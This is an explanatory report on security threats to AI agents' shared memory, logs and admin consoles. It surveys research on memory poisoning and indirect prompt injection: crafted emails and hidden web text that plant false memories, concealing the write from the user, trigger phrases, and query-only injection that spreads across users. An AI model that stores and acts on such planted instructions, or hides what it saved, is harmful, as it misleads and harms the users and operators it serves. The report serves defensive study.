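# Security of Shared Memory, Logs and Administrative Interfaces in Deployed AI Agents

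## What are an agent's memory, logs and administrative interfaces, and who might attack them?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and takes actions through tools such as email, files or databases. Companies use agents to answer customers, search records, write code and make payments. The model retains nothing between conversations, so developers add ordinary software around it. A memory store keeps information for later sessions. A log records what the agent did, for debugging or audit. An administrative interface lets staff change the agent's settings, credentials and users. An attacker who gains access to any of these can steer the agent, falsify the information it relies on, read what customers told it, or lock its owners out.

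### The parts of a deployed agent

A hypothetical online shop runs three agents at its support desk. The intake agent reads customer mail, the assistant agent answers questions from the shop's staff, and the refund agent issues payments. All three share one memory, one log and one console, the administrative interface that the managers use.

At each step the software gives the model a single text, called its context, which contains the developer's standing instructions, the current request, and anything the software has fetched from memory or received from tools. The model can only produce more text, either an answer or a request to use a tool. To pay someone, for example, it writes a request naming the payment tool, an amount and an account, and the software makes the payment.

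A gateway is the server that connects the agent to models, tools and message channels, and it usually holds the credentials for all of them. OpenClaw, a program for running AI assistants, is one example. Its *Gateway architecture* describes a single long-running gateway that manages every connection to services such as WhatsApp, Slack and Telegram. Administrators' programs also connect to this server, as do phones and computers on which the agent can run commands or record the screen. Whoever controls the gateway therefore also controls the agent's access to these services and devices.

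*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) separates an agent's short-term memory, which the software clears when a session ends, from its long-term memory. This report covers long-term memory, especially shared memory, a store that more than one user or agent reads or writes.

Logs tend to hold more than their owners expect. A trace, the log of one agent run, contains the prompts and tool results, so it can include anything a customer wrote or a tool returned. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, noted in its threat analysis of OpenClaw that session logs keep full conversation histories on disk indefinitely unless someone sets them to rotate. Investigators need this detail after an attack, but it also makes the logs worth stealing.

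The administrative interface may be a web page, a command or an API (a set of requests that other programs can send). OpenClaw's *Control UI* describes a web page, served by the gateway, where operators can inspect devices, configuration, conversations and pending approvals, and import memories. The page hides some functions from people with limited roles. This alone does not block access, and the gateway still checks every request.

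### From a customer's mail to an action

Suppose a customer has moved and writes to the support desk with her new address. The address passes through four steps before it affects anything.

The first step is writing to memory. The intake agent reads the mail, the model produces a short note about the new address, and the software saves it. No employee types or approves the note. According to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026), agents also write to memory when a user tells them to remember something, when they summarise a conversation or read a web page, and when another agent passes them information.

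Next, the software stores the note, indexes it for later searches, and may merge it with other notes, compress it or eventually discard it. This stage can change what a note means even when no attacker is present. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment called PASB, in which a user made a claim in one session and the researchers tested the agent in a new one. The stored notes sometimes expressed the claim more confidently than the user had, and the agents relied on the claim less after the researchers edited the notes.

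The software retrieves the note perhaps three weeks later, when an employee asks the assistant agent where to send a replacement. It searches for related entries, often by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and copies the best matches into the model's context. It matches entries by topic, without considering whether the note is true or who supplied it, unless the developers add a check.

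Finally the agent acts. The model produces a shipping request with the new address, and the software carries it out.

The phases write, store, retrieve and act are enough to follow a single entry through this cycle, but surveys divide it differently. Lin and colleagues add a phase in which memories spread between agents and users, and another in which operators delete entries or restore an earlier state.

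Suppose the mail falsely states that the shop has waived its receipt requirement for this customer. The agent can store and later use this false note in the same way as the true one. This is memory poisoning, which means causing a false or hostile entry to be stored in an agent's memory, where it affects later sessions. Schneider (2026), in *Memory poisoning in AI agents*, gives the example of an injection in February that does its damage in April. If a monitor examines one conversation at a time, the February mail looks unremarkable and the April action looks authorised. Cleaning up is also hard. Schneider points out that staff may be unable to find the message that caused the trouble if the agent has stored weeks of mail summaries without provenance, the record of where an entry came from and which earlier entries the agent derived it from.

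### Why stored text can act as an instruction

A well-built database application fixes in advance what each field is for, so if a customer types a database command into the surname field, the application stores it as a surname. In SQL injection, an attacker enters text that a careless application passes to its database as a command. Developers learned to prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the customer's text separately so that the database engine never interprets the text as a command.

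Language models have no equivalent. David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in 2025, that a model draws no inherent distinction between data and instructions. It predicts the next token, a fragment of text, from all the text so far. The shop's rules, the employee's question and a retrieved note arrive in one stream. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing text in material that the agent reads, and the model follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. When the attacker has no direct access to the system and works through a document or an email, this is usually called indirect prompt injection.

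Ordinary database records can also do harm. A false account number in a payments table sends money to the wrong person. But the program's code fixes in advance what an account number can influence, whereas a memory entry can affect any decision the model makes while the entry is in its context, including which tool to use. Lin and colleagues cite an experiment in which a retrieved memory overrode the user's explicit instruction and determined the tools, their order and their inputs.

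David C accepts that marking retrieved text as data, or training models to prioritise genuine instructions, makes attacks harder. He doubts that such methods will ever prevent prompt injection as reliably as parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. He compares the model to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into acting on its behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to limit what a deceived model can do. His argument rests on how current models work, so it does not rule out a future design that enforces a boundary between data and instructions.

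The risk from a memory also depends on where the software places it in the context. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* describes MemoryTrap, a flaw that Cisco researchers found in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A developer copied a software project, let the agent help and approved the installation of a missing component. Hostile content from the project then reached the agent's persistent memory and its global hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at set points. It also influenced the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model treats as highly trusted. Anthropic closed this path by removing user memories from the system prompt, though a memory can still influence a model from a less trusted position.

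OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes widely used lists of software risks, drew on more than 100 contributors for its top ten risks for agentic applications (OWASP, 2025). Memory and context poisoning is on that list as ASI06, but logs and consoles have no separate entry. The closest is ASI03, identity and privilege abuse. Sotiropoulos (2026) illustrates it in *Agentic Security* with a powerful GitHub credential that leaks to a less privileged agent. An attacker then uses that agent to expose or delete a private code repository.

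### Who is asking, and what they may do

A principal is a person, agent or service to which an administrator can give permissions. Consoles and gateways rely on authentication, which checks which principal is making a request, and authorization, which decides whether that principal may do what it asks. At the support desk, a manager and a trainee can both sign in, but only the manager is authorized to raise the refund limit.

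The same device can pass one of the two checks and fail the other. When a browser that already has read access requests administrator access, OpenClaw blocks the broader connection until someone approves it, even though the gateway already recognizes the browser.

A token, in the security sense, is a string that grants access to whoever presents it, unless the system binds it to a device or key. According to OpenClaw, its gateway issues a token to each approved device and also requires the device to sign a fresh random challenge, so the token alone is not enough. Other identifiers can be mistaken for tokens. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* warns that a session key only selects a conversation and proves nothing about the person using it.

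An agent is also a principal, and it should not inherit every right of the person it serves. OSV, a public database of software flaws, records that OpenClaw's safeguard against an agent changing its own gateway's settings was too weak. The safeguard was a list of forbidden changes, which the developers replaced with a short list of permitted ones because "the model/agent is not a trusted principal". Only the owner could start the vulnerable process, but the developers kept the severity rating at high because a deceived model could misuse the owner's access.

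An OpenClaw gateway supports a single operator or a team whose members trust one another. It does not separate the data of different tenants (customers or groups that share a system but whose data must stay apart). By default, an agent running outside a sandbox (a restricted environment) can read every agent's sessions, including other users' transcripts. Organisations that serve several tenants therefore need a separate gateway for each.

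The support desk fits this model badly. Its customers have no accounts on the gateway, but their mail reaches an agent, and OpenClaw treats everyone who can message an agent with tools as sharing that agent's authority. Removing the payment tool from the intake agent helps only partly, because the refund agent reads the same memory. David C relays a rule that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. The shop can apply this rule to the intake agent immediately, but to apply it to the refund agent three weeks later, the software must have kept a record that the memory entry came from a stranger's mail.

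### What an attacker may want

Security engineers have long sorted harm into damage to integrity, confidentiality and availability, which here correspond to corrupting, spying and locking out. Taking control should be a separate category because an attacker who controls an agent or a console can often do the other three as well.

| Component | Take control | Corrupt | Spy | Lock out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
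| Memory store | A customer's mail leaves an entry that the refund agent later follows as an order to pay. | A false entry doubles the return period, and the assistant agent repeats it to staff. | A customer's question draws out another customer's address. | Thousands of junk entries crowd genuine customer notes out of search results. |
| Log | An intruder copies an administrator's token from a trace and uses it to enter the console. | An employee deletes the records of refunds to a friend. | A contractor with access to traces reads private customer mail. | An intruder encrypts the log, and staff cannot investigate disputed payments. |
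| Administrative interface | An intruder uses the console to order the refund agent to pay an account. | An intruder quietly raises the limit for automatic refunds. | An intruder reads staff conversations through the session viewer. | An intruder removes every manager's access and changes the password. |

Some harms do not fit neatly into the table. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* describes gradual drift, in which biased sources fill an agent's memory until its behaviour changes, even though no single entry is hostile. Defenders can also cause a lockout, since a filter that rejects too many entries deprives staff of legitimate memories, as Lin and colleagues note.

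### Attackers by starting access

The attacker with the least access is a stranger who has no account but can send mail, and who must hope that the intake agent stores something useful to him. In some experiments the attacker did not contact the agent and only altered a web page that it later visited. OpenClaw's developers say that most failures amount to "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked". They give no counts, but this is a reasonable warning against looking only for sophisticated break-ins.

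An ordinary user can question an agent directly. At the support desk, this might be an employee who can use the assistant agent but has no administrator rights. An attacker in this position sees the agent's replies and can adjust the next attempt. David C expects attackers to need several tries and suggests that failed tool or API calls may reveal an attack early.

The next attacker is an outsider who has taken over a colleague's account. Authentication does little to stop him once he has a valid password or token, because the system treats him as the colleague. He can use whatever the colleague could, and the log records his actions under the colleague's name.

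An attacker with network access to the console is harder to rank. A sound login keeps them out, but if it fails they may gain an administrator's powers, which is why they rank above someone with a colleague's limited account. Some failures expose less. OSV's *OpenClaw's Gateway Control UI bootstrap config required Gateway auth* (2026) records a flaw that let people read configuration data without a valid token, which is serious but well short of control. The attacker's position on the network also matters. OpenClaw automatically approves direct browser connections from the gateway's own machine, so access to that machine is more useful to an attacker than access to another one in the office.

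An insider with administrator rights has the most access of any attacker, and can alter settings, read traces and edit memories without breaking in. OpenClaw's trust model treats anyone who can modify the gateway's configuration as a trusted operator, so it offers no protection against this insider. The shop needs another safeguard, such as a copy of the log that the administrator cannot change.

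This order ranks attackers by their access, which has little to do with how likely an attack is. Anyone with an email address can be the stranger, while the shop may have only two administrators. Attackers can also move up the ranking. If a stranger's email induces the assistant agent to send him a trace that contains a console token, he can move from the bottom to the top without guessing a password.

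## How can an outsider write to an agent's memory?

A stranger who can only email the shop's support desk cannot open the memory store, but the intake agent saves notes from his email there using its own permissions. Access control on the store does not stop this, because the shop has authorized the agent to write to it.

*AgentPoison* (2024) describes an earlier attack that requires much more access. The attacker places malicious records in an agent's database and searches for trigger phrases that make the agent retrieve those records when the phrases appear in a later query. The paper reports success against three agents. But Tian, Zhang and colleagues note in *InjecMEM* (2026) that this attacker edits the database directly. An intruder who can do that has already got past the database's defences. In more recent experiments, the attacker can usually only influence what the agent reads.

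*MemoryDojo* (2026) defines that influence narrowly. The attacker alters one tool result, such as the text that a mail tool returns, and leaves the system prompt, the user's request, the memory software and all later tool results alone. The altered text becomes part of the record of that session, from which the software updates the memory store when the session ends. (Some agents also write to memory in the middle of a session.)

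An outsider can write to an agent's memory using text that the user may have no chance to notice. IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes a demonstration by the security firm Forcepoint in which a travel assistant visited a web page containing text that human visitors could not see. A separate program extracted all the readable text from the page, hidden and visible, and passed it to the model as plain text, so the model could not tell which parts were hidden. The assistant stored a fake travel provider as a useful fact and later recommended it.

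### What makes an agent save something

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four write channels by what starts the write and what decides its content. In the paper, compaction means condensing a long history into a short summary, and a skill is a saved procedure that the agent can follow again.

| Channel | What starts the write | What decides the content | Support-desk example |
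|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | Text telling the agent to remember something | The text itself | A mail dictates a refund rule and the intake agent copies it. |
| Standing policy | Material that seems to fit a saving rule in the system prompt | The model's judgement | A mail mentions a refund rule in passing and the agent files it as useful. |
| Compaction | A full context or the end of a session | The summarising prompt and the model | The agent condenses a day's mail and the false rule survives in the summary. |
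| Experience turned into a procedure | A new kind of task, a correction or a recovery from an error | The model's judgement that the steps are reusable | The agent saves a refund routine that includes a step suggested by the attacker. |

Dash and colleagues find nine structural weaknesses behind these channels. Two are in the model itself, which does not reliably separate instructions from data (the problem David C described) and loses track of which source a statement came from once several sources share its context.

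Two more weaknesses are in the prompts that developers write. Rules for saving memories are often vague, telling the agent to keep whatever is relevant or important, and compaction prompts seldom tell the model to treat outside material differently from the user's own words. In the Help Net Security interview *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Cisco researcher Idan Habler calls this mixing of untrusted and trusted material "trust laundering".

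The other five are in the surrounding software. It stores whatever entry the model decides to save, without checking it. All sources share one context, so any of them can influence what the agent saves. An outsider can make compaction happen sooner by supplying long material that fills the context. Agents save new skills without inspection. And an agent that refines its own skills may build later steps around a hostile one, because it treats every error-free run as confirmation that the procedure works.

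If developers taught the intake agent to disregard every command in a mail, they would close much of the first channel, but the agent could still accept a false refund rule phrased as an ordinary statement, which contains no command. Dash and colleagues call this a weak-signal attack. They also tested four existing prompt-injection filters, which were less effective against such statements than against explicit commands.

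The MPBench benchmark has 3,240 attack cases of six types. The researchers ran it on OpenClaw and on Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, using the open model GPT-OSS-120B in both. After each task, they used a second language model to judge whether any entry in the memory store contained the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it. They then opened a new session, made a related request and checked whether the agent's behaviour reflected the entry.

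Averaged over the attack types, OpenClaw stored the hostile content in 34.25% of cases and Hermes in 66.67%. Once stored, the content affected later behaviour in 17.40% of cases for OpenClaw and 64.70% for Hermes. Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to the agents' designs. Hermes saves more freely, compacts its memory at only 2,200 characters, and copies persistent memory into the system prompt at the start of each session. These features help Hermes remember its user but also make it easier to poison. OpenClaw consults its memory only when the agent calls a search tool.

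The averages do not show that one kind of command was stored far more often than another but affected the agent only slightly more often. On OpenClaw, a command triggered by an ordinary affirmative reply from the user entered memory 67.89% of the time, compared with 18.25% for a plain command to remember something. But only 13.79% of the entries from triggered commands had any later effect, compared with 44.23% of those from plain commands. Multiplying the two rates gives overall success rates of 9.4% and 8.1%.

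MPBench acknowledges two limitations. It covers only one model, and in the email, web and Slack cases the hostile text arrived in a block labelled as untrusted outside data, whereas a deployed agent would fetch it through a tool. The labels may have made the agents more cautious than they would be in use.

### From a saved note to a wrong refund

An attack of this kind works only if three things happen in turn, so its end-to-end rate is a product:

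P(success) = P(stored) × P(retrieved if stored) × P(acted on if retrieved)

Each factor after the first counts only the cases that passed the previous stage, so the formula does not require the stages to be independent.

Suppose 40% of the stranger's emails containing the false receipt waiver described earlier leave a note in shared memory (the numbers here are invented). When he later requests a refund, the software retrieves the note half the time, and the refund agent pays without a receipt in 60% of the cases where it sees the note. The end-to-end success rate is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 12%. A researcher who measured only the last stage could accurately report 60% for the same attack.

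That calculation covers one refund request, but a stored note can affect several, which makes memory more attractive to the attacker than a single conversation. If he makes five requests, each with an independent 30% chance of retrieval and payment, a stored note produces at least one wrong refund about 83% of the time. With the chance of storage included, the overall chance of a wrong refund rises from 12% with one request to 33% with five. Real outcomes are unlikely to be fully independent, because the same software tends to fail in the same way. The true figure is therefore probably between 12% and 33%.

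Checks on writing also become more useful to the shop the longer an entry stays in the store, because it can affect more requests. For a single request, halving any of the three factors halves the risk. With five requests, halving the chance of storage still halves the total risk, to about 17%, but halving the chance that the agent acts on the note reduces it only to 22%.

### Hiding the write from the user

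An attacker who wants a note to survive for weeks must also keep the user from noticing it. Agents usually tell their users what they have done, and a user who reads that the agent saved a strange rule can delete it. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) therefore counts an attack as successful only if the agent stored the false memory, gave no sign of it in its visible reply, and acted on it in a new session.

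The researchers assumed an attacker who could send one email and received no feedback. They trained a language model, MemGhost, to write such emails by testing its attempts on a local imitation of a personal agent. They then sent the emails through a real mail server, among harmless messages. Of the 108 cases in their benchmark, they used 52 for training and held back 56 for the test.

When the agent checked the inbox on a schedule with no user present, MemGhost succeeded in 87.5% of cases (49 of 56) against OpenClaw with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. It succeeded in 71.4% (40 of 56) against an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code SDK and running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rates fell to 75.0% and 48.2%, respectively, when a user had asked for the inbox check and could read the reply. Across all six models tested, success rates ranged from 71.4% to 91.1% without a user and from 21.4% to 76.8% with one.

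The 21.4% score is for MiniMax-M2.5, which stored the false memory in 98.2% of those cases. Its score would have been worse if it didn't tend to print its reasoning in its replies, where the user can see the write. Zhang and colleagues point out that such attacks may be harder to notice in models that show less of what they are doing.

Five cruder, handwritten email templates never achieved full success against the stronger models, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6, although the simplest succeeded in 78.6% of scheduled runs with Grok 4.1 Fast. MemGhost also worked against agents and memory software it had not been trained on. With GPT-5.4 and scheduled checks, it succeeded in 82.1% of runs on Hermes, and in 85.7% on OpenClaw after the researchers replaced the agent's memory files with Mem0, a memory system that searches by embeddings.

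The way Zhang and colleagues selected their cases probably raises these figures. They began with 200 candidates, planted each false memory directly in OpenClaw running GPT-5.4, and kept the 108 that produced the intended behaviour. This suits a study of delivery and concealment, but it excludes many memories that the agent would have ignored. It therefore raises the last factor in the formula, most obviously for OpenClaw running GPT-5.4.

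They also tested MemGhost against three existing defences. DataSentinel, which inspects each incoming email, missed 91.59% of the attacks. AgentDoG, which reviews the complete record of an agent's run, missed 93.46% on OpenClaw and 40.38% on the Claude Code SDK. Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in outside material, still stored the false memory in 49.07% of cases. No whole number of cases out of 56 gives any of these percentages. The Meta-SecAlign figure would fit 53 of the full 108 cases, which include those used to train the attacker, so the defence results deserve less weight than the main ones.

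A simpler measure worked better. The researchers added a sentence to the user's request asking the agent to report what it had checked and done. Full success against OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 dropped from 75.0% to 1.8%, or one of 56 cases, and against Sonnet 4.6 it dropped from 48.2% to 23.2%. But OpenClaw still stored the false memory in 67.9% of cases. The request for a report exposes the write without preventing it, so someone has to read the report and remove the entry, and no one is there to do that when the agent checks the inbox on a schedule.

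### Where stored memories fail to take effect

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured the three stages separately. In the attack, which the paper calls sleeper memory poisoning, a user gives an assistant a document that contains hostile text, and the assistant stores a false memory about the user, for example that she always wants her exported files sent to a particular server. The attacker reuses one template across many documents and false memories.

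The researchers tested storage with 700 pairs, each consisting of a document and a false memory. In 500 pairs, the memory concerned conversation, such as a preference or belief, and in the other 200 it concerned an action. When the models controlled their own memory through a tool, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of the conversational memories and 91.5% of the action memories, while Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2% and 6.5%. When a separate program monitored the conversation and selected what to keep, the rates fell for all six models, and GPT-5.5's dropped to 75.0% and 46.5%.

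The model accounts for only part of these differences. GPT-5.5 stored fewer false memories when the researchers ran it in a set-up modelled on Claude's or Gemini's, which presented documents and memory tools differently.

To study the later stages, they placed 400 false memories directly in a store with harmless ones, so that a model that rarely stored anything would still give them enough cases. Half the new requests were related to the false memory and half were not. For action memories, the retrieval software found the entry in 94% to 98% of related requests but only 13% to 18% of unrelated ones. Once the entry was in context, the agents acted on it in 60% to 89% of the related cases. (The paper's introduction presents this last range as a retrieval rate, but the results make clear that it describes use after retrieval.)

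Results for the complete chain were less uniform. For related requests, the end-to-end rate ranged across models from 3.0% to 66.0% for actions and from 41.0% to 73.9% for conversation. For unrelated requests it never exceeded 5%, so a false memory about receipts would threaten the refund agent far more than an agent that schedules deliveries. A low storage rate can also keep the end-to-end rate low. Sonnet 4.6 acted on 60% of the relevant action memories it retrieved, but multiplying by its storage rate of 6.5% and its retrieval rate of 94% gives less than 4%.

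Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some attacks by hand on commercial websites, where ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts. This confirms that the problem exists in deployed products, but it does not measure how often such attacks succeed there, because the researchers tried only attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory.

Stronger warnings in the system prompt helped, but unevenly. One set, which the researchers refined automatically, cut the rate at which Kimi-K2.6 stored conversational memories from 95.0% to 6.2%, but the rate rose to 64.6% after the attacker adapted to the new prompt. With the same warnings, Sonnet 4.6 stayed at zero even against the adapted attack.

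In Tian and colleagues' experiments, retrieval is the main obstacle. The attacker types a single prompt to the agent and can inspect the internals of its language model, but not the memory software. The attacker therefore resembles a user attacking other users, as in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025), more than a stranger sending mail. However, Tian and colleagues show that a compromised tool could deliver the same text. One part of the prompt ties the memory entry to a topic, such as health, and another steers the model towards an answer the attacker has chosen.

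Researchers filled a memory system called MemoryOS with synthetic conversations from 19 subject areas, injected one hostile entry for the target topic, and kept adding harmless conversations from other areas. They then asked about 50 questions per area and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds, mainly using the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. MemoryOS retrieved the hostile entry for 46.5% of the questions. When it did, the model gave the attacker's answer 76.6% of the time, so the attack succeeded on 35.6% of all questions. On MemGPT, another memory system, the corresponding figures were 37.2%, 48.6% and 18.1%.

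Both systems record every interaction, so storage does not reduce these results, but retrieval falls over time as newer entries compete with the hostile one. On MemoryOS, average retrieval fell from 61.4% for the first question on the topic to 35.4% over the first fifty. Text that the researchers had optimised for the 7-billion-parameter model also failed completely on the 3-billion and 14-billion versions until they optimised it on two sizes together. The attack also depends on the memory system keeping the original words. The support desk's intake agent writes its own short notes, which would probably destroy the optimised text, though Tian and colleagues leave such systems to future work.

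### Why the rates cannot be ranked

| Source | High figure | What it counts | Attacker's starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulipaka and colleagues | 99.8% | Conversational memories that GPT-5.5 stored | A document that the user supplies |
| Zhang and colleagues | 87.5% | False memories that OpenClaw stored, concealed and acted on | One email, with no feedback |
| Tian and colleagues | 76.6% | Answers chosen by the attacker, among questions that retrieved the entry | One prompt, with access to the model's internals |
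| Dash and colleagues | 67.89% | Delayed commands that OpenClaw stored | Text labelled as outside data |

These percentages are not a sound basis for ranking the attacks because they measure different stages of different attack chains. The 99.8% figure stops at storage, the 76.6% figure starts after retrieval, and only the 87.5% figure covers everything from delivery to action. The test behind the 87.5% figure also required concealment, which made it harder, but its selection of cases made it easier.

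Reported success rates differ widely even for the same agent. On OpenClaw, the best attack in MPBench reaches about 9% when its rates of storage and later effect are multiplied, compared with 87.5% for MemGhost. MemGhost's training may explain part of this gap, as may the different model, the warning labels in MPBench and the removal of ineffective memories from the benchmark used to test MemGhost. Nobody has run the two attacks under the same conditions.

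Researchers also disagree about what counts as a stored memory. *MemSecBench* (2026) compares the store before and after the write session and counts a write only if an entry was added or changed, whether or not the tool call reported success. It excludes failed writes from the later stages instead of counting them as successful defences. This is sound practice, but a cautious agent's rates in those stages may be based on very few cases, and they are a poor measure of its overall safety unless the storage rate is reported with them.

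### Use outside the laboratory

The best evidence that outsiders write to assistants' memory in practice comes from marketing. Microsoft (2026) described a practice it calls AI Recommendation Poisoning. Companies put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites, and clicking one opens the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in. The request asks for a summary, but it also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to favour it in future. Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies, all of them real businesses. Anyone can add such a button with ready-made tools.

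Microsoft counted attempts and did not measure how many assistants saved the recommendation. It notes that the effect varies between assistants and has changed over time as their makers added protections. The promoted company's text arrives in place of the user's own request, so a defence that labels mail and web pages as untrusted would not cover it. MPBench does not cover it either, because it excludes attackers who can send messages as the user.

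In a case from October 2026, the security firm Forever Security found a file named AGENTS.md in a customer's downloads folder, according to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*. Coding agents look for files with this name and follow them as standing instructions. This one resembled ordinary engineering notes but contained instructions to install malware and hand over session tokens. The firm says it stopped the attack before serious damage occurred, and that it reproduced the behaviour with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

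Unlike the memories in the experiments, an instruction file does not need a model to decide to save it. Once the file is on disk, the first factor in the formula is 1, and an agent that starts in the same folder may load the file without searching for it. The researchers suspect that a compromised website made the browser download the file, but they could not establish how it arrived. They advise users not to start agents in the downloads folder and to read any instruction file they did not write themselves.

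IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* reported in November 2026 that attackers were not yet using memory poisoning broadly and that most demonstrations came from security researchers. This assessment rests mainly on David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia, who thinks organisations have time to prepare. It is consistent with both cases, since Microsoft found many advertisers but no criminals, and Forever Security reported one infected machine.

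Kasabji gives no counts, however, and explains why they would be hard to obtain. An attack through an ordinary email or web page may involve no malware, stolen password or compromised account for existing security tools to find. Microsoft could search for its 50 prompts because they were in links with recognisable wording. That search would not have found a false refund rule in the body of a customer's email.

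## How does a false memory reach other users and agents?

The refund agent can act on the stranger's false receipt waiver because it reads the same store as the intake agent. Sharing a store puts what one principal writes into another's context, so employees who never saw the email can end up relying on it. It also increases the number of requests that can retrieve the note, since any user's question might do so, as well as the attacker's.

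Developers accept this risk because shared memory saves work. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) describes ShareMem, a system in which an agent applies what it learned with one user to another user's task while keeping personal preferences separate. The paper still recommends obtaining consent and adding safeguards against unintended sharing before deploying such a system.

| Arrangement | How a write reaches someone else | Support-desk example |
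|---|---|---|
| One store, many users | The agent retrieves a note from one user's session while serving another user. | A trainee's question leaves a note that changes the answer a manager receives. |
| One store, many agents | An agent retrieves what a different agent saved. | The intake agent saves the false waiver and the refund agent pays because of it. |
| Separate stores joined by messages or files | An agent copies a stored entry into a message or document, and the recipient's agent saves it again. | A supplier's assistant reads the shop's returns guide and remembers the waiver. |

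A false memory written once to a single shared store can reach every user and agent, because they all read the same copy. If agents keep separate stores, each one has to save the content again for it to spread further, and the chain ends at any agent that doesn't. Researchers tested all three arrangements in test environments, with simulated users, research datasets or real agent software under their control, so the rates they measured don't show how often false memories spread inside companies.

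### From one user to another

The text that becomes a false memory can still come from outside the system. *Zombie Agents* (2026) describes a scenario in which an agent reads a hostile web page while handling one support ticket and saves part of it as a procedure. Days later, the agent retrieves the procedure for a different user's ticket and sends some of that ticket to an outsider.

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues) describes MINJA, an attack by an ordinary user who cannot edit the agent's memory store or alter anyone else's requests. The agent saves past requests with its reasoning and retrieves similar ones as worked examples when a new request arrives. The attacker wants the agent to substitute one thing for another, for instance to look up patient B whenever another user asks about patient A.

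The attacker begins with a normal question about patient A and adds a false reason for consulting patient B's record instead. The agent follows this reason, and the software saves the exchange. He then asks similar questions, each with less of the false explanation. The agent's earlier reasoning is now among its examples, and it repeats the substitution. After four or five rounds, the explanation is gone, and the store contains an ordinary-looking question paired with the wrong reasoning. When a colleague asks a genuine question about patient A, the software is likely to retrieve the stored exchange because the two questions are so similar.

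Dong and colleagues tested MINJA on three agents: RAP, which shops on a simulated website; EHRAgent, which writes code to search hospital records; and a question-answering agent they built. The agents ran on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. On average, they produced the attacker's reasoning for 98.2% of the attack requests, then repeated it for 76.8% of the victims' later requests. The second figure ranged from 57.0% for EHRAgent on a hospital dataset called MIMIC-III to 98.9% for RAP with GPT-4o. Performance on unrelated requests fell by less than two percentage points for RAP and EHRAgent, so other users would have had little reason to suspect anything.

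The stores were small, however. In the tests on RAP and EHRAgent, the researchers mixed 15 attack requests with 50 harmless ones, in a store that began with four records or none. None of the 50 concerned the victim's patient, drug or product, so the store held few or no genuine records on that subject. A real hospital's agent would probably have genuine records about the same patient. When the researchers raised the number of harmless requests from 25 to 100, the attack rate on MIMIC-III fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. But on eICU, another hospital dataset, it fell only from 95.6% to 88.9%, and on RAP it hardly changed. *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) provides some independent support, reporting that a query-only attack on an undefended agent with a shared store succeeded in 65.3% of 150 trials.

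MINJA reaches other users only because they share a memory bank with the attacker. Dong and colleagues state this assumption and argue that the design is common, citing several agent frameworks and a ChatGPT setting called "Improve the model for everyone". The ChatGPT example is weak because that setting lets OpenAI train its models on conversations, which is different from copying one customer's saved memories into another's context. Dong and colleagues also point out that an attacker could get around separate stores by taking over an account, but the attacker would need a stolen login for each victim, whereas the original attack needs only the attacker's own.

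MINJA also relies on an agent that saves its exchanges more or less as they happened. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack designed for memory systems that save only a few reworded facts, as the shop's intake agent does. One of the paper's settings is a workplace assistant that extracts facts from a shared channel and keeps them in one store for all the channel's members. The paper gives Claude Tag, Anthropic's team agent for Slack, as an example of an agent that builds up context for a whole channel. In such a design, any member, or anyone who has taken over a member's account, can influence what the agent later tells the others.

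The attacker posts a sentence containing a false statement and a trigger, a phrase that will later make the memory software retrieve the statement. The software might discard the trigger as noise, store it separately from the statement or reword it. Wang and colleagues therefore write the sentence so that its two parts make sense only together, and they make the trigger resemble a name, because models tend to copy names unchanged when they summarise. They also adjust the trigger until texts containing it have embeddings close to each other and far from those of ordinary requests. The entry then stays out of search results until a request contains the trigger.

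The attack's highest success rate across several kinds of agent and memory system was 95%, so a typical deployment could be considerably safer. The attacker also needs the trigger to appear a second time. He can hide it in a document that a colleague asks the agent to summarise, choose a phrase that colleagues are likely to type, or post it himself. MINJA does not need this second step. Dong and colleagues tested it on questions they had not used in the attack, which only had to mention the same patient, drug, product or term. Wang and colleagues therefore overstate its limitation when they object that it requires text written for each target question.

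### Contamination without an attacker

A colleague can cause the same kind of error by accident. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, give the example of a clinic where one user asks how many patients came last year and explains that she means the past twelve months. The agent answers correctly and saves her definition. Another user later asks the same question, meaning the calendar year, and gets the wrong number. The first user's definition was right for her own question, but the agent applied it to everyone.

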